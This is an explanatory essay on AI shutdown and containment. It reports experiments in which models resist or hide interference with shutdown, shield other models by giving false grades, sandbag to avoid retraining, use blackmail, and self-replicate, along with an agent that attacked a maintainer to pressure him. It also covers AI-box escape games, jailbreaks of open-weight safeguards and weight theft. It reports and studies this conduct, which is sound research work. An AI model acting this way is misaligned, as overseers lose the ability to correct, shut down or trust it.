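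Training a model against a published test may also improve its behavior on that test more than it reduces the underlying tendency. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures. In one invented scenario, an AI laboratory told a model to run an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. The model had already objected, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, although most sometimes interfered openly.

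This scenario tested the same willingness to let people change an AI system as a shutdown would. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates because they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

At least one related incident has happened outside the laboratory. After a volunteer maintainer of open-source software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Nobody was trying to turn the agent off, but like the models in Anthropic's test, it put pressure on a person who was obstructing it.

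### Models that protect other models

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent's work. Under the company's rules, doing the job properly would get that agent shut down or deleted. Although nobody asked them to, all eight models protected the other agent in some runs, for example by giving it false grades or interfering with its shutdown.

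Kahn reports that in 99.7% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of an agent with which it had interacted well in the past. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. Open refusal is a much smaller problem for an off switch than hidden interference, because people can see that they need another way to stop the system.

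The researchers created these relationships by giving each model a record of 47 rounds of games with the other agent. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes three versions of the record, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. Models protected even uncooperative partners, though less often. A model may infer from a record of high trust what the researchers expect, so the team also tested replacing the games with small talk about subjects such as the weather and astronomy.

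Some models also interfered with their own shutdown more often when they knew of another agent. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of runs when it knew of one and in 1% when it did not. Yang found the same effect in a separate experiment on four models, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*. The rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. But not every model reacted this way, and one of the three patterns of behaviour Yang describes is full compliance.

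These results matter because developers use AI models to monitor other AI systems. A monitor that hides a system's misbehavior could keep people from noticing the problem, even if the system would not have resisted being turned off.

Lynch and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to judge records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they told the judges that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, compared with 16.7% when told that the label "compliant" would have that effect. A stricter definition of compliance cut the 85.6% error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, but the comparison is unfair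 to Claude because the records concerned matters that Claude models often treat as morally important.

### Habit, role-play or self-preservation

The experiments leave open three main explanations for why a model might resist shutdown. The model may have learned a habit of finishing tasks, because developers reward models during training for reaching the right answer. It may be imitating the many stories in its training text in which a threatened machine fights back. Or it may reason that it needs to survive, for its own sake or to achieve something later.

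These explanations predict different results when researchers change one feature of a test at a time.

| Change to the test | Habit of finishing tasks | Role-play | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the shutdown after the task is done | Resistance stops | Depends on the story | Resistance continues |
| Make the shutdown permanent | Little change | More resistance if it adds drama | More resistance |
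| Remove the dramatic details | Little change | Less resistance | Little change |
| Shut down a different machine that the task needs | Resistance continues | Less resistance | Resistance stops |

For the maths problems, the evidence favours habit as the explanation. All three models in DeepMind's test complied once their work was done. A reader of Palisade's post rewrote the instructions so that allowing the shutdown earned the points normally given for finishing the problems. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never interfered, and codex-mini did so once. Adding that the model would never run again made almost no difference.

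That last result conflicts with one of Palisade's. When Schlatter and colleagues told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model they tested resisted more. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fiction, though self-preservation could also explain the result. DeepMind found similar signs in Gemini. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, and this share rose to 89% when it had received a warning in advance.

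Claude Opus 4's blackmail is harder to explain as habit, because the model had no assigned goal in the replacement-only version. Some models in that version wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the replacement would share their priorities, or cited ethical rules that did not exist. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. Role-play is a serious possibility, because an affair, a deadline and an unreachable boss resemble the plot of a thriller. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real, which would be odd if it were only acting, although a model playing a part might also say the situation was real.

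A habit of finishing tasks explains shutdown resistance least well when a model protects another model, because finishing the task properly would get the other model shut down. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause. The team's suggestions included role-play and an overly broad lesson from safety training about not causing harm. A model might also save another model's weights because they look valuable. The follow-up includes a test of this, with a customer database in place of the weights. A model that rescues both equally often is probably protecting company property.

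Apparent self-preservation can disappear when researchers remove a misunderstanding. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, from March 2026, describes a test in which models learned that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would lead to retraining instead of release. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in 60.5% of runs, and its written reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. Making the test's documents clearer cut the rate to 4.2% for R1, and from 31.6% to 0% for o3. Misunderstanding is a less certain explanation for o3's low scores, because OpenAI does not show outsiders the model's full reasoning.

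How far developers can trust a clean test result depends on why models resist shutdown. If a model resists out of habit or because it is playing a role, developers can look for the situations that trigger the resistance and train it away, and a model that then passes many varied tests has probably improved. But a model that reasons about its own survival might accept shutdown whenever it suspected a test, and so pass all of them. To tell these cases apart, developers would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or ways to identify its motives without relying on what it writes about them.

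## Keeping a dangerous system isolated

A developer that cannot tell whether a model would accept being switched off might still run it safely if the model can reach nothing outside its own computers. LeCun's sandbox is one such arrangement. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the podcaster Sam Harris went further. He thought that anyone building a system that might become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, had to keep it away from the internet, the financial markets and people's bank records. Yudkowsky answered that this would not save people from something significantly smarter than they are.

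### Isolation and usefulness

An AI system on a computer sealed in concrete, with no cables running out, would harm nobody, but it would also be useless. To get any benefit from the system, somebody has to look at what it produces, and whatever that person does in response is an effect of the system on the world. Each extra kind of access makes the system more useful and gives it another way to do harm.

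| What the system can do | What people gain | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that anyone sees | Nothing | Only through a flaw in the barrier |
| Answer yes or no | Help with single decisions | By steering those decisions |
| Write answers, designs and code | Much of what an expert adviser offers | By persuasion, or through a hidden flaw in a design |
| Use the internet and people's accounts | Finished work | Directly |

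Even a system that can only answer yes or no can communicate a lot. A series of 33 answers has 2³³ possible outcomes, about 8.6 billion, which is enough to single out any person alive. But the system could exploit this only if it could predict what people would do with each answer, so the number of outcomes is a poor measure of how much it could control.

A narrow channel works best when nobody has to trust the answer. Suppose mathematicians ask a system to prove a theorem. A simple, separate program checks every step, deletes the proof, and reports only whether it was valid. A dishonest system gains very little, because a false proof fails the check. But few valuable questions have answers that can be checked this way. If doctors ask for a new drug, they learn whether the answer was honest only by making and testing the drug, and by then the answer is already outside the isolated system.

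### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers took up the problem in a 2009 talk about the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his four conditions for keeping the process under control:

1. Create the AI inside a simulated world.
2. Allow no "red pills", a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill reveals to the hero that his world is a simulation.
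3. Allow no input from outside.
4. Go slowly.

Chalmers was chiefly concerned with information leaking into the simulated world. People would watch that world, but its inhabitants would learn nothing about the watchers, not even how they reacted. A system with no information about human beings would have difficulty manipulating them.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that a completely leakproof system would be pointless, because a system has to affect people to be useful, and it does so as soon as they observe it. He thought people would almost certainly fail to confine a superintelligence to a virtual world if it wanted to get out.

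Developers of language models break his third condition before they first run the finished model, because its training text covers psychology, computer security and confidence tricks, and includes published discussions of how an AI might persuade people to release it from isolation. They can hardly avoid this, since a model trained on nothing about people or their languages could not answer people's questions.

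### An AI that only answers questions

A less severe proposal lets the system know about the world but allows it to act only by answering questions. Bostrom named such a system an Oracle AI, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control one, including physical barriers, limits on which questions people ask, and utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. It also considers resetting the oracle after each answer, so that it cannot pursue a plan over many conversations or gradually win somebody's trust.

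The choice of question matters because an answer can change the thing it describes. If an oracle announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An oracle that had learned to give correct answers would therefore have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, and it could do damage without being connected to the bank.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Resetting an oracle makes it safer but less useful. If it forgets everything, it cannot scheme across conversations, but it also cannot spend a month on a research project, and a very capable system would be most valuable on long projects.

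### The AI-box games

Any barrier that people can open depends on those people keeping it closed. Yudkowsky tested whether they would by playing an AI in private online chats. In March 2002 Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, who could let the AI out. The game would last at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 if Russell had not let the AI out by the end. In July Yudkowsky played David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers had been sure that they would refuse, but both let the AI out.

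After the second game, Yudkowsky published a suggested set of rules:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including by ignoring its arguments or dropping out of character.
- The AI must persuade the gatekeeper to release it voluntarily. It does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing certain words, or by handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
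- The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- That player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can produce one and it works.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

The game is harder for the AI than real life would be, because a human plays the AI and the rules ban dangerous blueprints. Other rules make the game easier. A real laboratory could require several people to agree, let them consult outsiders, and check the supposed cure for itself. A real gatekeeper might also believe that a mistake would kill everyone, whereas Russell and McFadzean had little to lose.

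Yudkowsky later played three more games, in which the gatekeepers had put up much larger sums. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that criticises the secrecy, quotes him as saying that he won one and lost two. His overall record is therefore three wins in five, which would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. He did worse in the games with larger sums, but three games are too few to show that the money made the difference. Another player, Tuxedage, reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, which suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on who is playing.

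Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read one and say they would never have fallen for it. He wanted them to face the possibility of an argument they had not thought of. But the secrecy prevents anyone from judging whether the same approach would work on an engineer guarding a dangerous machine. A gatekeeper might have given in, for example, because a publicised win would make people take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky says he followed his own ban on real-world inducements in the first two games, but readers have only his word and the gatekeepers' for what happened. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are good evidence against the narrow claim that a person who is certain of refusing will refuse.

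His larger argument does not depend on the games. He told Harris that nobody can list everything a smarter opponent might try. A medieval engineer shown the design of a modern air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a room, because it uses physical laws he has never heard of. The human mind may likewise be full of unknown weaknesses. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for things as simple as noughts and crosses, where a person can work through every possible move. That exception favours the proof checker, whose designers can keep the channel simple enough to examine completely, but it does not cover hours of free conversation with the system.

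### Why Tyson gave up "unplug it"

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson is probably the best-known person to have publicly abandoned the off-switch argument. He explained why in his closing remarks at a New York debate on 13 February 2018, transcribed in the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). Tyson had said that he did not fear AI, because he could unplug an unruly one or, "since this is America", shoot it. He then heard a podcast on which Harris put that remark to a guest whose name Tyson had forgotten. As Tyson remembered it, the guest answered that the AI "gets out of the box every time".

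The guest was almost certainly Yudkowsky. In the conversation that MIRI published two weeks later, Harris quotes Tyson's line about the gun and the plug, and Yudkowsky replies with the story of the box. "Every time" seems to be Tyson's own wording. Yudkowsky described only his first two games, both of which he won, and not the two he later lost.

Tyson gave his audience an argument as well as the slogan. Suppose some chimpanzees suspect a trap and agree not to enter a room. A person throws in a banana, and they go in. The chimpanzees didn't foresee the banana, and people might likewise fail to foresee what something much cleverer than them would do. This is a good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty that the box would hold, but it doesn't show how capable a system would have to be to put people in the chimpanzees' position.

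His later remarks vary. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that he dismissed the idea of mechanised AI overlords at the Rev 4 technology conference. In March 2026, at the debate recorded in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he called AI that surpasses all human intelligence "lethal" and wanted a treaty against building it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said at the same debate that there was plenty of evidence that people could contain a superintelligence, but he did not say what that evidence was.

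### Can anyone prove that a program is harmless?

If developers could calculate in advance whether a program would cause harm, they could isolate only the dangerous ones. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no general method for calculating this can exist. The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

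The argument about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it would hurt people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I for it.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in a way that can hurt nobody, and does something harmful as soon as T finishes.
4. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and causes none if T runs for ever.
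5. Ask Harm about the new program. Its answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a procedure that must give the right answer about every possible program, and a developer does not need one. People can tell that a program that prints only the first hundred prime numbers will stop. A cautious developer could run only the programs it can show to be safe and reject all the others, including many harmless ones. Turing's theorem does not prevent engineers from proving specific properties of particular safety-critical software, as they already do.

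A barrier can also work without predicting what a program will do. A computer without network hardware stays off the network whatever program it runs. The theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so the question can be answered in principle, although finding the answer might take longer than the age of the universe.

The objection leaves developers with a practical problem, since nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is harmless. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person wrote, and "harm" has no exact definition that a proof could use. These two facts are better reasons to doubt that isolation will work than the halting problem is.

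### From the box to the internet

The debates about boxing assumed that developers would at least try to keep a powerful system isolated. At the 2026 debate, one panellist recalled hearing for years that no one would be dumb enough to put such an AI on the internet. (The transcript credits Schmidt, but the remark fits Soares, who was also on the panel.) Companies now routinely give agents internet access and the passwords and digital keys to email, code and payment accounts.

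People connect AI agents to outside systems because that access makes the agents worth buying. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of technology and government at Harvard, told an audience at the American Museum of Natural History that by 2030 she would like agents to negotiate purchases for her and represent her in meetings, provided they came with a warranty. An isolated agent could do neither job. Many companies run agents in sandboxes but allow whatever outside access the work requires.

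The number of gatekeepers has also grown. Yudkowsky had to persuade one person, whereas a popular agent deals with many people, each of whom can give it access to something. If each of 1,000 people had only a 0.1% chance of granting access they should have refused, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would do so. One unwise permission would seldom be a disaster, but a safeguard that depends on nobody ever giving in gets weaker as the number of customers grows.

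### Layers of isolation

Defenders of isolation can accept nearly all of these objections and still make a good case for it. Most of the objections concern a superintelligence, but developers can start with a weaker system. If that system makes clumsy attempts to escape, like those Garfinkel expected during training, close monitoring can give developers a warning each time. Developers can also remove the network hardware, start every task with a fresh copy, withhold any password the task doesn't need, and hire people to attack the barriers before relying on them.

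They can also require several people to approve any new access. A single argument could persuade all of them, which would be a common-cause failure, so approvers with different information and different employers give more protection than three colleagues who read the same message.

Laboratories that study deadly viruses are a fair precedent. They use airlocks, protective suits and strict procedures, and they contain most of what they handle for years, but they occasionally fail. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died after catching smallpox at a Birmingham medical school that housed a smallpox laboratory. Quarantine and vaccination stopped the outbreak. The precedent supports combining isolation with a way to deal with escapes, but unlike a virus, a capable AI system might study the people guarding it.

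Testing can show that a barrier holds against the systems and attackers that have tried to breach it. It is weaker evidence that the barrier will hold against the next model, which may be more capable than its developer realises. Isolation has already failed, for example when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A developer would need to strengthen the barriers before each increase in ability, which is possible if progress is as gradual as LeCun expects and the developer measures it accurately.

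Isolation also protects people only for as long as it lasts. Suppose half the danger from a model arises while its developer is studying it and half after customers start using it. Isolation that removed 99% of the danger during the study period would reduce the total by just under half. To do better, the developer would have to keep the model isolated and forgo most of the income from it, or learn enough during the study period to make it safe to release.

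## Copies outside the developer's control

In June 2023, LeCun said that any AI would sit in a data centre with an off switch. His employer, Meta, had offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but other people had been downloading them for three months. Meta could have cut the power to every server it owned without affecting the copies on those people's computers.

Other people can get a company's model if the developer publishes the weights or if someone leaks or steals them. A rival can also train an equally capable model, and a sufficiently capable system might copy itself.

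### Published weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model or ban anyone from using it. Users can often retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer could withdraw the model only by persuading everyone with a copy to delete it.

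On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so Z.ai could no longer decide to withhold it.

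*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards on two earlier open-weight models barely hindered its tests.

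### Leaks and theft

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop soon reported that several torrents offered the model. A torrent lets people who download a file pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. At Meta's request, the hosting site Hugging Face removed its copies within days. The removal made LLaMA slightly harder to find but did not affect the copies people already had.

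In a letter to Meta, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), two American senators warned that a model like LLaMA, once public, would always be available to bad actors. They were right about that, though LLaMA was weak by today's standards and its leak caused no catastrophe. By July 2023 Meta was publishing the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

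Developers that keep their weights private have to protect them from thieves. The largest ones address this in their safety frameworks, which are published rules that match safeguards to model capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated state-sponsored ones. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended particularly strong protection for models that could automate AI research, and acknowledged that one company's security is worth much less if other companies do not match it.

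One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. According to Tunguz (2026), Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. A thief could copy a file that size in about 19 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 13 days at 10 megabits a second. Slowing the transfer gives staff time to notice the theft, provided the thief cannot turn off the limit.

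A stolen model would be even harder to recall than a leaked one, because the thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know that a copy existed.

### A rival's version

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still see the same abilities appear elsewhere, because its rivals use similar chips, data and methods. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It thought the model so good at breaking into computers that it gave access only to selected organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI put both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. This suggests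 that Anthropic's lead was shorter than reported, though it doesn't show that the two models were equally capable.

One country's caution does not stop developers in another from releasing a model, either. In June 2026, while American officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8, a less restricted Anthropic model, on agentic tasks.

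A rival can also save time through distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Distillation requires access to the original model's answers, so a developer that withholds a model altogether at least denies rivals this shortcut.

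A developer cannot switch off a rival's model. The rival may be able to, but stopping a dangerous ability requires every company whose models have it to make that decision separately.

### How far behind open-weight models are

If a developer withholds a dangerous model, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long it will be before anyone can download an equivalent.

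Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) took the best open-weight model's score and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models could complete. AISI tested hacking ability, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are secret.

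| What the comparison covers | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Tests with secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

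The estimates depend a good deal on the method. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on secret tests, and Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The estimates show no clear trend over time. AISI's estimate for hacking has fallen from a range of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate has risen from an average of three months before October 2025.

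All these figures count from the day a closed model became public, so they leave out the time between a withheld model's completion and the public release of an equivalent. Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model in December 2026 and never releases it. If other companies' public models match it in March 2027, and open-weight models follow four to seven months later, anyone will be able to download an equivalent starting sometime between July and October 2027. A lag of eight to ten months would move that to between November 2027 and January 2028. These dates assume that past lags are a guide to the next one, and AISI warns that it cannot predict from its result whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

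### What the delay is worth

A delay does little to lower a long-term estimate of catastrophe unless people use the time to prepare. Suppose that an ability, if widely available now, would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years. Keeping it out of circulation for the first six months lowers the chance to 0.95%. If people spend those months building defences that halve the remaining risk, the chance falls to 0.475%.

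Defenders can use the time before a similarly capable model's weights are published to look for vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as similarly capable to Mythos Preview, though Barry's estimate suggests that it may still have been some way behind.

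Finding a security flaw doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could create working exploits from repairs that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. Publishing a repair may therefore help attackers if updates reach users slowly.

People who find the lag reassuring can argue that it lets society keep adapting. If open-weight models always trail by six months, defences that take four months to prepare will be ready for each new danger, but defences that take eight will leave everyone exposed for two months each time. This approach suits hacking fairly well, since defenders can use the same model to find flaws and fix them. It is much less clear what anyone would fix in six months to prepare for a system that escapes human control. Developers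 could improve their monitoring and tests, but nobody knows how long that would take.

### Scarce chips and open defences

Few people own the hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would need about eight top-end AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This concentration gives governments and cloud companies some control even over a model that anyone can download.

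Scarce chips make it hard for a lone hobbyist to run the biggest models, but they would not stop a company or a well-funded criminal group. Eight chips fit in one server, and people can rent them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so a dangerous model need not be among the largest. Running such a model is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models whose performance it matched.

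Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Z.ai makes a similar case for openness. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools, instead of a few companies controlling them.

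AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights, and that nobody can take an open-weight model away from the people who rely on it. These are good arguments for publishing many models. The users who lost GPT-4o would have valued that permanence, but it also means that nobody can switch off a published model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Systems that copy themselves

A self-copying system would have to obtain its own weights, find another computer able to run them, and start working there without help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) was the first study to report models completing the whole process, after earlier evaluations had found them failing at some of the parts. A model that can copy itself when asked may not do so unprompted, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025)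 describes a test in which agents run a busy computer service and nobody mentions copying, to see whether they copy themselves anyway.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports tests of self-replication at Anthropic on cheap household devices. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026.

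These tests were simplified, with some security steps removed (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). The researchers said, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

Computing power is a serious obstacle. The models that can copy themselves reliably are too large for cheap devices, and a model small enough to fit may be extremely slow. Saxton reports that a 26-billion-parameter model spread across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. A larger model could run on rented servers, but it would need money, and the provider could close its account. If it used hijacked computers instead, their owners might notice the extra load.

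Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to take days to double its numbers. Suppose it takes three days and 1,000 copies already exist. If people removed none, there would be a million in about 30 days. If people removed 40% of the copies every three days, the number would still grow by 20% each time (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and reach a million in about 114 days. If they removed 60%, it would shrink by 20% each time and fall below one in about 93 days. To eliminate the copies, people would therefore have to find more than half of them every three days and keep doing so for months, with no central machine to turn off.

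### What computer worms suggest

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human input. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw a month earlier. Security companies and researchers took control of web addresses from which the worm received instructions. This largely cut off its creators but did not remove the worm from infected computers, and hundreds of thousands still had it a decade later.

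WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017. It effectively had an off switch, because each copy first tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address to study the worm and accidentally stopped most of the outbreak. Variants without the check soon appeared.

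Both worms show that software can survive long after everyone wants it gone. An AI system would be easier to find in one respect, because even a small model is thousands of times larger than Conficker and uses much more computing power. But it could be harder to remove, because Conficker could spread only in the few ways programmed into it, whereas Zhou and Freeman found that a small model could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. A fix that stops a worm might only lead an AI system to try another way in.

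The worms are weaker evidence about catastrophe. Conficker's surviving copies did little harm, partly because they could do almost nothing without new instructions from the worm's creators. Surviving copies of an AI system might not need instructions, but a model small enough to hide on household devices would be far less capable than the frontier models of its time.

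## Whether developers would hold back a dangerous system: the incentives

Most of the trouble with copies would not arise if developers refused to release dangerous models, and they have good reasons to refuse. An AI that killed everyone would kill its developers, their families and their customers, so nobody could profit from it. Tobacco companies, by contrast, profited for decades from a product that killed customers slowly and spared executives who didn't smoke. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he thinks people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

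Lesser dangers are also bad for business, since an agent that ignores instructions or deletes files is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should make companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from quality.

This argument assumes four things:

1. The developer can tell that the system is dangerous.
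2. The developer would bear enough of the harm to care.
3. Rivals do not press the developer into taking the risk.
4. Every developer able to build such a system makes the same decision.

### How much of the harm a developer bears

A developer would lose everything it has in a catastrophe, but its loss would be tiny compared with everyone else's. Take a company worth $1 trillion that could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model now, with a 1% chance that the model destroys civilisation. The expected cost to its shareholders is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the release is worth it to them if they count only money. The executives would also be risking their own lives, which should make them more careful. But people still try to climb Everest, even though roughly 1% of those who try die there.

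Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of the safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms go at full speed, and by 5% if both keep level with safety research. Both firms do better at full speed unless the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. At a constant risk of 4% a year, they still do better at full speed, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is about one in three.

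The model also gives good theoretical support for trusting developers. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. The leading firm then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, without any government telling it to. Self-interest is therefore a much better safeguard against a large and obvious danger than against a risk of a few per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about other people's losses.

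### Trading safety for speed

A developer may accept a risk because it expects a rival to take the same risk and win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a race to build the first powerful AI:

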